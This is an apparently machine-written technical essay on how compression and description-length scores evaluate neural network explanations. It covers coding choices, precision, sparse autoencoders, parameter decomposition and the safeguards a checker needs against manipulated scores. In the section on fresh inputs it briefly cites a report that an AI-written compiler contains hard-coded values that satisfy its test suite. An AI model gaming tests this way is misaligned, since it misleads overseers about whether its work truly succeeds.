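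Compression is still part of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plans. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says, as a best guess, that certain types of compression are the way to communicate a network's structure. It also says that many of these thoughts are half-baked, and that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

### The same labels under different codes

The choice of code can matter as much for large data sets as for a small circuit. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier measured this in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). Their task was to send the labels of a collection of images to a receiver who already has the images, and they counted everything the receiver needs to know about the neural network.

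The comparison starts from a uniform code, which treats all ten labels as equally likely. The variational code sends the weights only approximately, as a distribution over possible weights. Its length is the number of bits needed for the labels plus a term that measures how far this distribution departs from one the sender and receiver agreed on beforehand. The prequential code sends no weights, because the sender and receiver train the same network as the labels arrive. Large transformers got their short codes for enwik9 by the same method.

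| Code | MNIST, 60,000 handwritten digits | CIFAR-10, 50,000 small photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 199,000 bits | 166,000 bits |
| Variational | 22,200 bits | 89,000 bits |
| Prequential | 4,100 bits | 45,300 bits |

On the handwritten digits, the variational code is more than five times as long as the other code for the same labels. Blier and Ollivier picked the best network for each code, so part of the difference may come from the networks. They had expected the variational code to do well because its training method directly minimises the code length. Someone who had tried only that code would have greatly underestimated how much regularity neural networks find in the labels.

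### Looking for a natural language

Theorists usually avoid choosing a specific description language. *Law without law* (2017) fixes "any universal monotone Turing machine" and defines complexity relative to it, which is fine for results that ignore additive constants. Those constants can matter for short descriptions, and researchers have made several attempts to single out one language or code for them.

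An obvious way to choose a description language is to pick the one with the smallest interpreter. Suppose everyone agrees on a language L, and another language V has an interpreter of m bits in L. By the invariance theorem, a description in V can be at most m bits shorter than the best description of the same object in L. Limiting m therefore prevents anyone from building a million-bit string into V. But V can still shorten a favoured description by up to m bits, and the 232-bit BLC interpreter is ten times as long as ARC's best explanation.

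The agreed language L is also a free choice. Measuring each language's interpreter in the language itself doesn't avoid this, because a designer can always add a very short instruction that means "run the rest as a program in this language". Restricting the choice to small languages still leaves more than one candidate. *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* presents several tiny machines whose programs form a prefix code, including Keraia, another binary form of lambda calculus. Ordinary BLC programs don't form a prefix code, and Tromp's prefix-free variant changes how programs deliver their output.

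Müller tried to derive a natural choice of computer from the idea that unnatural computers are hard to imitate. U_bad needs one extra bit to imitate U_nice, while U_nice needs about a million to imitate U_bad. Suppose a universal computer reads random bits one at a time, and the bits read so far determine which computer it imitates on the rest of the input. The bits then produce a random walk from computer to computer, skipping any bit that would lead to a computer that isn't universal. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares would form a stationary distribution. Computers like U_bad would get tiny shares, and an average over all computers, weighted by these shares, would no longer depend on a choice of machine.

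No such distribution exists. Müller constructed an endless sequence of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M_i turns into the next one with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that starts at M₁ follows this sequence forever with probability at least

(1 − ½) × (1 − ¼) × (1 − ⅛) × … ≈ 0.289

and so may never come back to where it started. The walk does have a stationary distribution on some smaller sets of computers. One example is a set in which a certain string of bits always resets the computer to the same machine, but someone has to pick the string and the machine.

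Renaming outputs creates a more general obstacle. If a set of computers has a stationary distribution, it still has one after a fixed computable scheme renames every computer's outputs, and no mathematical property favours the old names over the new. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail for this reason. The adding network has the same ambiguity, because its ten output units have no built-in order. If someone numbers them at random, the description of the rule has to include the numbering, which takes log2 10!, or about 21.8 bits.

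Statisticians have a more modest solution, which picks the best code once someone has fixed a set of models. Grünwald and Teemu Roos describe it in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019). A code's regret on some data is the number of bits by which it exceeds the best model in the set, chosen with hindsight. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code has the smallest possible worst-case regret. For each possible data set x, let p̂(x) be the highest probability that any model in the set gives it. These values add up to some number C that is greater than one, so they don't form a code, but dividing them by C makes them one:

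L(x) = −log2 p̂(x) + log2 C

The regret is log2 C bits for every x. A code that does better on one data set must do worse on another, because this code already satisfies the Kraft inequality with equality.

One example is the code for the positions of the adding network's three exceptions. Under each model in the set, every answer has the same probability of being an exception, independently of the others. For 100 answers, C is about 13.2, which gives a regret of 3.7 bits. The table compares NML with a code that states the number of exceptions and then their positions as an unordered set.

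| Exceptions | Best model in hindsight | Number, then positions | NML | NML, error rate at most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 19.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 | 100 | 103.0 | 103.7 | 175.5 |

With NML, the whole description of the adding network takes 72.7 bits, compared with 73.5 for the unordered set. The explainer no longer has to justify one way of coding the positions over another.

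For some sets of models, such as normal distributions whose mean could be any number, C is infinite and the NML code doesn't exist. In such cases, Grünwald and Roos multiply the probability under each model by a luckiness function before taking the maximum and normalising. This function is a weight that expresses where the user hopes the data will fall. The last column of the table uses a simple one, with weight one for error rates up to 10% and zero for higher rates. It saves about two bits if there are few exceptions but adds about 72 if there are 50. The user has to choose this function, as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

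NML also assumes a fixed set of models. If all three exceptions involved the digit 7, a set with a separate error rate for each digit might give a shorter code. But if the explainer can choose between sets, the description has to specify which one it uses, and the length of that specification again depends on the description language.

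## How much can precision and the error model change the score?

The adding network's answers are digits, which a code can list exactly. But the ten scores behind each answer are real numbers, as are the weights and activations of every network. A real number can have infinitely many digits, so the length of its description depends on how many we choose to keep.

### How finely to record the data

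For a digit with probability p, the code length is −log2 p. For a real number, a model such as the normal distribution gives a probability density instead, which is probability per unit interval and can be greater than one. A normal distribution with standard deviation 0.001 has a density of about 399 at its centre, and −log2 399 is about −8.6. An explainer who centres a spike like this on each of the network's 1,000 scores gets a total of about −8,600 "bits", although no file can have a negative length. Each halving of the spikes' width lowers the total by another 1,000, without limit.

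The total becomes a real bit count once the checker fixes a spacing δ between recorded values. Each recorded value then stands for an interval of width δ. If the density p(x) barely changes within that interval, its probability is about p(x) × δ, and the length is

−log2 p(x) + log2(1/δ)

When a spike is narrower than δ, the density changes within the interval, so the formula no longer applies. The interval's probability is still at most one, so the code length can't fall below zero. *The Minimum Description Length Principle and Model Selection in Spectropolarimetry*, which chooses between models of polarised light, includes a term for 1/δ in the length of every residual, the part of a measurement that the model doesn't explain.

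Suppose one explanation predicts the adding network's 1,000 scores with normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, and a better one has errors of standard deviation 0.25. The table gives the bits needed to correct each explanation's errors.

| Spacing δ | Errors of 1 | Errors of 0.25 | Saving | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,105 | 313 | 1,792 | 6.7 |
| 0.1 | 5,369 | 3,369 | 2,000 | 1.6 |
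| 0.001 | 12,013 | 10,013 | 2,000 | 1.2 |

Once the spacing is well below the size of the errors, finer recording adds the same number of bits to both descriptions, so the saving stays at 2,000 bits while the ratio shrinks towards one. An explainer who reports a compression ratio can therefore improve it just by recording the data more coarsely.

### How finely to state the parameters

The explainer also has to state the numbers in the explanation, such as an average or a weight. *A Short Introduction to Model Selection, Kolmogorov Complexity and Minimum Description Length* (2010) recounts that statisticians usually treated such parameters as infinitely precise until Rissanen gave each one a length of log2 √n bits, or ½ log2 n, where n is the number of data points.

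To see where this comes from, suppose the parameter is the average of n measurements with standard deviation σ, and the explainer rounds it to a grid with spacing h. Halving h adds one bit to the parameter. A coarse grid makes the data longer instead, because the model is slightly off for every measurement. On average, rounding adds

(n × h² / 24σ²) × log2 e

bits to the data. The total is smallest at h = σ√(12/n), or about 3.5σ/√n. Four times as much data halves this spacing and so adds one bit to the parameter, which gives ½ log2 n plus a constant that depends on the parameter's range. At the best spacing, rounding lengthens the data by only 0.72 bits. Another bit of precision would save 0.54 bits, less than it adds.

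An average of n measurements is uncertain by about σ/√n, so digits beyond that precision would mostly record noise. *Thinking about the brain* describes this as an information gain of ½ log2 n bits, because n data points narrow the range of plausible values by a factor of about √n. *Predictability, complexity and learning* gives (K/2) log2 n bits, to leading order, for a model with K parameters.

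A code can leave the parameters out of the message and learn them from the data as it goes along, but *Codage arithmetique pour la description d'une distribution* (2007) gives a lower bound showing that it still needs nearly ½ log2 n extra bits per parameter on average. For the adding network's error rate, with n = 100, ½ log2 n is 3.3 bits. The NML code's regret was 3.7 bits, which is the same amount plus a small constant.

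### The score of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that reconstructs the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into D feature activations, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero feature activation by that feature's direction, a learned list of numbers as long as x, and adds the results to approximate x. These directions form the dictionary. L0 is the average number of nonzero feature activations. Training keeps L0 small while minimising the squared difference between x and its reconstruction.

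Ayonrinde and colleagues score an SAE by the bits needed to send its feature activations to someone who already has the decoder:

L0 × (B + log2 D)

Each active feature takes log2 D bits to identify and B bits to record how active it is. The paper's example is a set of SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000. B is 7, which corresponds to 8-bit numbers without the sign bit, because feature activations are never negative. The score is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. GPT-2's own activations at this layer are 768 numbers per token, which take 768 × 7 = 5,376 bits, so the SAE's description is 3.8 times shorter.

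They also compare the SAE with a lookup table that has one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and give its length as 13,993 bits. That is 7 times the 1,999 bits in the index, but their formula adds B (7 bits) to the index instead of multiplying by it, which gives 2,006 bits. If each entry held the activations for all 128 tokens, one index would cover the whole sequence, at 15.6 bits per token. That is 90 times shorter than the SAE's description, and the score allows it because the score leaves out the dictionary.

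#### Precision of the feature activations

With B = 3 instead of 7, the SAE takes 1,145 bits and the raw activations take 2,304, so the ratio falls to 2.0. With B = 15, the ratio rises to 6.0. The index bits don't depend on B, so they make up most of the SAE's description when B is small. When B is below about 1.4 bits, the raw activations take fewer bits than the SAE.

Raw activations can be negative, so in the same 8-bit format they also need the sign bit, which raises their length to 6,144 bits and the ratio to 4.4. The features and raw activations don't have to use the same precision, so an explainer who used 3 bits for the features and 15 for the raw activations could report a ratio of 10.

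In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) forced each activation to be zero or one because they were concerned that ordinary SAEs can hide uninterpretable information in the exact strengths. This would reduce B in the score to zero and the GPT-2 example to 950 bits. But in their experiments on small language models, the restriction made reconstruction worse and raised the language model's loss. It also produced features that fired on more than half of all tokens, whereas no feature in the ordinary version they compared fired on more than 10%.

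Quirke and colleagues used a language model to explain the features and test the explanations. Binary features did better on this test on average, but slightly worse when features were weighted by how often they fired. They suspect that the information had moved from low activation strengths into the frequent features. If so, a smaller B can lower the score without making the activations any easier to explain.

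#### The order and the independence of the features

Like the order of the adding network's exceptions, the order of the 65 active features carries no information. A code for unordered sets needs log2 C(25,000, 65), or 647 bits, instead of 950. This saves about 302 bits and reduces the score to 1,102.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also give a version of the score that uses how often each feature is active, and show that it can rank SAEs differently from L0. Suppose features A and B each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. An SAE could have one feature for each, or it could have three that never occur together: A alone, B alone, and both. The SAE with three features has a lower L0 (0.19 instead of 0.20) but a longer description (0.954 bits per token instead of 0.938).

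This preference comes from the code, because the two sets of features carry the same information. A code designed for at most one of the three being active would also need 0.938 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues code the features separately so that readers can understand each one on its own.

#### The dictionary

The dictionary has 25,000 × 768 numbers, which take 134.4 million bits at seven bits each. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out of the score because its size doesn't grow with the amount of data. Spread over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds 0.13 bits per token, but over 100,000 tokens it adds 1,344 and nearly doubles the score. With the dictionary counted, the SAE takes fewer bits than the raw activations only above about 34,000 tokens.

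Seven bits per number may be more than the dictionary needs. In 100,000 tokens, the average feature is active 260 times, and Rissanen's rule with n = 260 gives about four bits per number if we ignore the rule's constant. The dictionary would then add about 770 bits per token. A rare feature needs fewer bits per number than a common one because it is estimated from fewer data points.

### The 7% that the features miss

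The SAE explains 93% of the variance in the activations, so its 1,405 bits encode only an approximation of them. Ayonrinde and colleagues call the comparison with lossless raw activations "slightly unfair" for this reason.

To recover the raw activations at their original precision, the description has to include the residual. This estimate assumes that the activations and the residual are both normally distributed and spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, and that the activations need their full seven bits per dimension. The residual has 7% of the variance, so at the same precision it takes ½ log2(1/0.07), or 1.92, fewer bits per dimension than the activations. That leaves 5.08 bits per dimension, or 3,903 bits for all 768. Adding the SAE's own 1,405 bits brings the total to 5,307, only 69 bits below the raw activations, which removes nearly the whole saving.

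The alternative is to allow the raw activations the same error. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory gives the smallest number of bits that can describe data to within a chosen average error. For a normal variable with an allowed squared error of 7% of its variance, the minimum is again 1.92 bits, or 1,473 bits for 768 dimensions. A code with no features could therefore match the SAE's accuracy with about 5% more bits.

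Normal variables with equal variances are the hardest case for such a code, so the minimum for GPT-2's actual activations is at most 1,473 bits. It may well be below the SAE's 1,405. Reaching that minimum requires coding many values together. Rounding each number separately takes up to a quarter of a bit more per number, or about 1,670 bits in total.

| Change to the published comparison | Raw activations | SAE | Ratio |
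|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,376 | 1,405 | 3.8 |
| Three bits per number | 2,304 | 1,145 | 2.0 |
| Fifteen bits per number | 11,520 | 1,925 | 6.0 |
| Sign bit for the raw activations | 6,144 | 1,405 | 4.4 |
| Unordered set of active features | 5,376 | 1,102 | 4.9 |
| Dictionary, over 100,000 tokens | 5,376 | 2,749 | 2.0 |
| Residual at the raw precision | 5,376 | 5,307 | 1.01 |
| Same 7% error for the raw activations | 1,473 | 1,405 | 1.05 |

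The treatment of errors matters more than anything else in the table. With the residual and the unordered set, the SAE takes 5,005 bits, about 7% less than the raw activations. If the bits for the dictionary are also counted, spread over 100,000 tokens, the total rises to 6,349 bits and the SAE no longer compresses the activations.

The score can still be used to choose between SAEs. Ayonrinde and colleagues first fix the allowed error, train SAEs that stay within it, reduce the precision of the feature activations as far as the error allows, and pick the SAE with the shortest description. Under the assumptions above, SAEs with equal errors have residuals of about the same length, so the comparison can leave them out. It still has to include the dictionaries, which are larger for wider SAEs.

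The paper tested the procedure on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a mean squared error of 0.0150. Five bits per nonzero activation were enough, since rounding to that precision changed the error by only about 0.0001. Narrow SAEs had long descriptions because many features were active and their values had to be sent. These features were small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs had few active features but needed long indices, and their features looked like whole digits from the dataset. An SAE of intermediate width had the shortest description, and its features resembled pen strokes. Finding it required training many SAEs, which the paper lists as a limitation because it may take too much compute for larger networks.

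### A score that includes the missing parts

*Evaluating Explanations* measures how concise an explanation is by the number of bits for the feature activations. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) extended the score to cover most of the items in the table. Its score for each list of activations is the total number of bits for the unordered set of active features, the feature activations, the residual, and a share of the dictionary. Each number in the dictionary gets ½ log2 N bits, as in Rissanen's rule, where N is the number of tokens.

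This score has been used to compare SAEs with a method that groups directions into blocks. A block can represent a feature that varies in several ways, such as the orientation of a curve, and the code identifies the block rather than each direction in it. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes 164 bits. If each block has three directions, choosing the same 48 directions individually would take 497 bits. On activations from DINOv3, a vision model, blocks gave shorter descriptions than single directions, and the best size was usually two to four directions. Larger blocks leave a smaller residual but need more numbers per active block.

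Fel and colleagues code the residual only down to a tolerance, which they based on what people use the activations for. They rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and gave them to simple classifiers they had already trained. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely dropped until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% of the variance to keep 95% of its accuracy. So the same activations have different description lengths for different tasks, and a checker has to know which task the explanation is for.

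Their lengths are also estimates from a formula, not the sizes of actual files. The standard formula gives a component with variance v a length of ½ log2(v/δ) bits, or zero if v is below the tolerance δ. They replaced it with ½ log2(1 + v/δ) to avoid a sudden change at the tolerance. A component with variance exactly δ then gets half a bit instead of none, so the replacement would add 384 bits if all 768 components of a residual had that variance.

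### Which errors matter

Squared error treats all differences of the same size alike, whatever their effect on the network's behaviour. Suppose the adding network's two highest scores for some pair are 5.0 and 4.9. An explanation that predicts all ten scores 1 too high has a squared error of 10 but still gives the right digit. One that swaps the two highest scores gives the wrong digit, though its squared error is 0.02.

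Researchers can instead put the reconstructed activations back into the network and measure how much its loss rises. A language model's loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. The logarithm is usually natural, so multiplying the loss by 1.44 converts it to bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set on either the squared error or the loss.

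A small rise in loss can mean a large drop in ability. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a language model with 67 million weights and a loss of 2.71. When they kept only the parts that their method marked as important for each token, the loss rose by 0.23 to 2.94. The original model had reached that loss after 11.8% of its training computation, so an explanation that is allowed this much error could miss most of what the model learned afterward.

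The rise in loss also depends on which other parts of the model are replaced. Bushnaq and colleagues tested transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. They replaced all four of the model's feedforward layers with transcoders at once. In one setup, each transcoder got the inputs the original model would have produced, and in the other, it got inputs that included the errors of earlier transcoders.

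| Method | Rise in loss with clean inputs | Rise in loss with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | as low as 0.18 | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | as low as 0.32 |
| Bushnaq and colleagues' method | about 0.32 to 0.42 | about 0.32 to 0.42 |

Under a tolerance of 0.5, the same transcoders would pass one test and fail the other badly. Those trained with earlier errors had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which helps only when those errors are present.

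### Average errors and worst-case errors

Bushnaq and colleagues' method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Each subcomponent responds to one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. A second network predicts which subcomponents are important for each token. About 10,000 of the initial 38,912 subcomponents for 24 matrices ended up in use, and on average 205 were important for any one token.

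If a subcomponent is unimportant for a token, ablating it (removing it partly or completely) should hardly change the output. Removing all the unimportant subcomponents together is a weak test, because a lookup table can pass it. An explainer could invent a separate piece for each training text that reproduces the model's output on that text, and mark only that piece as important. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the output to stay nearly the same under every combination of full and partial ablations of the unimportant subcomponents. With a lookup table, many of these combinations would leave pieces for other texts active and spoil the output.

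No one can test every combination of ablations, so earlier versions of the method tried random ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained only against random ablations, an adversarial search for harmful combinations could make the reconstruction worse than random, even though it ablated only supposedly unimportant subcomponents.

Random tests miss such failures because small errors tend to cancel. Suppose 9,800 unimportant subcomponents each add either ε or −ε to a score. If the test keeps a random fraction of each, the total is typically around 57ε. An adversary who keeps only the positive ones gets about 4,900ε. Structureless errors cause the same difficulty in worst-case proofs about networks.

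VPD trains against both random and adversarial ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues then measured how far an adversary could push the ablated model's predictions from the original model's, given different numbers of steps to improve its choice of ablations. They report this as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode text from the original model using the ablated model's probabilities. The table converts their figures from natural logarithms to bits.

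| Steps of the adversary | Divergence as reported | Extra bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 40 | 1.35 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 3.84 | 5.5 |
| 160 | 25.26 | 36.4 |
| 320 | 40.22 | 58.0 |

A model that treated all 50,277 tokens as equally probable would waste at most 15.6 bits per token, so with 160 or more steps the adversary can still make the decomposed model worse than uniform guessing. Whether this decomposition counts as accurate depends almost entirely on how hard the checker looks for failures.

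Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a checker shouldn't demand complete robustness. In theoretical models where many circuits share the same neurons, the inactive circuits add a little noise that normally cancels out. An unrestricted adversary could keep only the noise of one sign and change the output, even if most people would consider the decomposition correct. To prevent this, their evaluation makes the adversary use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts (128 in the table above). Someone who edits a model to remove its knowledge of biology also applies one change to every text, so a failure that affects many texts matters more than one that requires ablations tuned to a single text. Bushnaq and colleagues have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they think much more is achievable than VPD has now.

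### Setting the exchange rate between two kinds of bits

Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, but a mechanism may involve several. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a way to merge subcomponents into groups by minimising a description length:

Σ s × (log2 k + α × r)

The sum runs over the k groups, where s is the number of tokens on which a group is important and r is the number of subcomponents in it. log2 k is the length of the index that names the group. α × r stands for the length of the group's weights, for a reader who wants to understand one token without already having the list of groups. The formula omits the length of the list itself, which is sent only once and becomes negligible for a large dataset.

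The procedure starts with every subcomponent in its own group and repeatedly merges pairs, favoring merges that shorten the description. It adds some randomness so it doesn't get stuck with an early choice. It merges until only one group remains, then goes back to the point where further merging stopped helping.

Merging two subcomponents saves an index whenever both are important, but adds unneeded weights whenever only one is. If they are important equally often, and c is the share of those tokens on which the other is important too, merging shortens the description when

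α < (c / (1 − c)) × ½ log2 k

For 10,000 groups, ½ log2 k is about 6.6. Merging two subcomponents then lowers the score if they coincide on more than 13% of their tokens with α = 1, 50% with α = 6.6, and 90% with α = 60. With 205 important subcomponents per token and no merging, the score rises from about 2,900 bits per token with α = 1 to 15,000 with α = 60.

If the checker avoided this choice by setting α to the actual length of a subcomponent, hardly any groups would form. In the model's feedforward layers, a subcomponent consists of 3,840 numbers, or 26,880 bits at seven bits each, and with α that high, only subcomponents that coincide on more than 99.97% of their tokens would merge. In practice, α reflects how much the researchers value short explanations of single tokens compared with groups that recur across many. Bushnaq and colleagues chose it by deciding how often two subcomponents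 should coincide before they merge. They didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups, because most subcomponents were interpretable without them.

### How the tolerated loss determines the bits per weight

The tolerance for errors also determines how precisely a description must state a network's weights. Near the end of training, the loss typically grows with the square of a small change in a weight. If the tolerated rise in loss is ε, the weight can move by an amount proportional to √ε, so it needs about ½ log2(1/ε) bits plus a constant. Making the tolerance four times smaller adds one bit per weight. A tolerance proportional to 1/n again gives Rissanen's ½ log2 n bits per weight, plus a constant.

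Bushnaq and colleagues apply similar reasoning to subcomponents. An error in a subcomponent does harm only on the tokens where that subcomponent is important, so one that is important more often needs greater precision to keep the total error below a fixed limit. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent that is important four times as often needs one more bit per number. This is partly why they penalise a subcomponent slightly more than in proportion to how often it is important.

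In many networks, however, some changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. For example, if the output depends only on the product of two weights, doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this with singular learning theory, which studies models whose best weights form such flat regions instead of isolated points.

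The theory measures the volume of the region of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. Specifying a point in a smaller region takes more bits, about λ log2(1/ε) in total. For d weights without flat directions, λ is d/2, which gives the ½ log2(1/ε) bits per weight from before. Flat directions reduce λ. With two weights and ε = 1/256, the total is about 8 bits if both weights matter, 4 if only one does, and 2 for a more degenerate example with λ = ¼.

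Urdshals and colleagues proved that, if the model can represent the true distribution of n independent data points, a two-part code can come within about λ log n of the ideal length, instead of (d/2) log n. Counting ½ log2 n bits for each parameter can therefore greatly overstate the description length a neural network needs.

They tested the connection on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights, which have published checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer evenly spaced values until the loss had risen by 0.5. They chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply around there, and they report similar results for other tolerances. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of values needed grew linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98).

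This is good evidence that the two quantities are related, but it doesn't confirm the exact formula. In the formula, the number of bits per weight, which is the logarithm of the number of values, is proportional to λ. Over a limited range, a straight line can fit either the number of bits or the number of values against λ. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. The true λ of a large transformer is unknown, and estimates of it depend on the estimation settings.

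A smaller error requires a longer description, and λ determines how much longer. If there are no flat directions, tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.005 adds ½ log2 100, or 3.3 bits, per weight. For 6.9 billion weights, that is 2.9 GB. If λ is a tenth as large, the same change adds 0.29 GB.

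## What would a checker have to fix in advance?

The choice of language, precision or tolerance can change a compression score by more than many explanations improve it. The score therefore means little unless the checker fixes these choices, and several smaller ones, before the explainer sees the data. The table lists what a complete procedure has to fix.

| What the checker fixes | Manipulation it blocks |
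|---|---|
| Target data, with a published hash | Changing the data afterwards, for example by lowercasing a text |
| Baseline | Comparing the description with a needlessly long alternative |
| Reference language | Building the rule or the answers into a custom language |
| A single self-delimiting string as the submission | Hiding information in file names, lengths and boundaries |
| Everything the decoder can read | Storing data in an uncounted file or model |
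| Integer or fixed-point arithmetic | Reporting a length for a file that decodes on only one machine |
| Data spacing, error measure and tolerance | Recording the data coarsely, or ignoring the errors that matter |
| Limits on steps and memory | Submitting a decoder that searches for ages or never halts |
| A way to draw fresh inputs after submission | Memorising the published examples |

### Committing to the data

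A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string. Once the checker publishes the hash of the adding network's 100 digits, anyone can later confirm that the score refers to those digits. The hash should cover the exact bytes the decoder must print. In Parameter Golf, such a hash would have settled in advance whether a decoder could print "nasa" for "NASA".

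The reference language should be older than the network. Publishing the language before the data protects less if the network already exists, because its designer may have looked at the network's answers.

### What the decoder can reach

The decoder reads the submission bit by bit and has to stop at the last bit on its own. If programs in the reference language don't mark their own end, the explainer can put the length in front. Grünwald describes a simple prefix code that writes a whole number k as about log2 k zeros, then a one, then k in binary. This takes about 2 log2 k + 1 bits, so it adds 13.5 bits to a 76-bit description and 41 bits to a million-bit description.

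Besides the submission, the decoder may read only items on a published list, such as the network's inputs. The list must exclude the network's weights, because a decoder that had them could run the network and output every answer from almost no description. The decoder must not be able to read the target data either. The checker has to load them for the comparison, and a decoder running in the same process might find them in memory. So the checker should run the decoder in isolation, save its output, and only then load the target data.

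Rounding differences between machines can prevent a file from decoding, and people can also exploit rounding deliberately. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) searched for inputs that broke a verifier's guarantees about a network, and found them because the verifier had not modelled rounding accurately.

A reference machine that uses only integer or fixed-point operations avoids this, since fixed-point numbers are integers with an agreed position for the decimal point. Recent compressors show that small neural networks can work this way. The decoder in *PerLIC* (2026) restores images on an ordinary processor, using an 8-bit integer network with 11,500 to 144,000 parameters. *Towards Practical Lossless Neural Compression for LiDAR Point Clouds* (2026) uses fixed-point arithmetic even for the softmax, the step that turns a network's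 scores into probabilities. A decoder with 144,000 eight-bit parameters would still add as much as 1.15 million bits to the description, unless it was already on the checker's list.

The time limit should be a number of steps on the reference machine. With a limit in seconds, the same submission could pass on a fast computer and fail on a slow one.

### Fresh inputs

When a network has too many inputs to test them all, the checker can draw new ones after the explainer has submitted a description, because a description can be overfitted to a fixed set of tests. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026) reports that a C compiler written by Anthropic's AI agents contains hard-coded values that satisfy its test suite. Testing 3,000 random inputs has a 95% chance of exposing a description that is wrong on one input in a thousand, but will almost certainly miss an error that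 occurs on one in a billion.

Neither the explainer nor the checker should control which inputs are drawn. If the inputs depended only on the submission, the explainer could make harmless changes to it until the inputs missed the errors it knew about. If the checker picked the inputs freely, it could favour one explainer over another. To prevent both, the checker can choose a long secret random number and publish its hash before anyone submits. After the submission, the checker reveals the number and computes the inputs from the number and the submission together. A second attempt needs a new secret number, because the explainer has seen the first set of inputs.

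The adding network has only 100 possible inputs, all of them already in the target data, so its score has to be based on the counting bound alone.

### What an open choice costs

A checker may want to leave some things open, such as the precision of the numbers in a description. The explainer can then try N codes and report the shortest result. To keep the evidence sound, the checker adds log2 N bits. If L_i(x) is the length of the data x under code i, the new length is

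L(x) = min L_i(x) + log2 N

where the minimum is over the N codes. Each code satisfies the Kraft inequality, so its shares 2^(−L_i(x)) add up to at most one over all possible data. The shares of the new lengths then satisfy

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ (1/N) × (sum of the shares of all N codes) ≤ (1/N) × N = 1

The new lengths therefore belong to a single prefix code that existed before the data, and the counting bound applies to it. In practice, the submission starts with log2 N bits that identify which of the N codes it uses. For a thousand settings, this adds 9.97 bits, which cancels the advantage of trying them all.

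Some codes can take fewer bits to identify than others. If the checker gives one default code half of the total probability and splits the rest equally among 999 others, identifying the default takes one bit and identifying any other takes about 11. For an open-ended list, the checker can identify the entry with Grünwald's code for whole numbers, which takes about 21 bits for the thousandth entry. A code that isn't on any list has to come with an interpreter in the reference language, and the checker counts the interpreter's bits.

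An explainer can try a billion descriptions of the same data within one code without correcting the score for the search, because the counting bound covers every codeword at once. But the score does need correcting for the choice of target, since someone who examines 1,000 networks and reports only the one that compresses best gains up to ten bits from the selection.

A tolerance for errors has a price too. Suppose the checker accepts up to five wrong digits from the adding network, so that the 40-bit rule passes without its three exceptions. Each possible output now covers all the tables that differ from it in at most five places, and their number is

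Σ C(100, j) × 9^j ≈ 4.5 × 10^12 ≈ 2^42

where j runs from 0 to 5. Descriptions of up to 40 bits can cover at most 2^82 of the 2^332 possible tables. The submission is only about half as long as the exact 76-bit description, but the evidence is slightly weaker, equivalent to a saving of 250 bits instead of 256.

### The same rule in PAC-Bayes bounds

Learning theorists have to fix a code in advance for a different reason. PAC-Bayes bounds limit how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over models that someone has to choose before seeing the training data. Since a distribution is equivalent to a code, a model with a high prior probability has a short description. A simple bound of this type holds for all models at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

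error on new data ≤ training error + √((L(h) × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here L(h) is the length of model h in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a single model chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). The proof sets this bound to δ × 2^(−L(h)) for each model and solves for ε. By the Kraft inequality, the bounds for all models add up to at most δ. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) derives a bound of this kind for any "pre-specified coding".

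With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a model of 1,000 bits can do at most 8.3 percentage points worse on new data. Choosing among 1,000 settings adds ten bits and raises this limit by only 0.04 points. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, count these extra bits in their own experiments. Their full grid of learning rates, model dimensions and rounding options has 4 × 18 × 5 × 2 = 720 combinations, which adds 9.5 bits. This is a small addition to their compressed network for handwritten digits, which takes about 3,100 bits.

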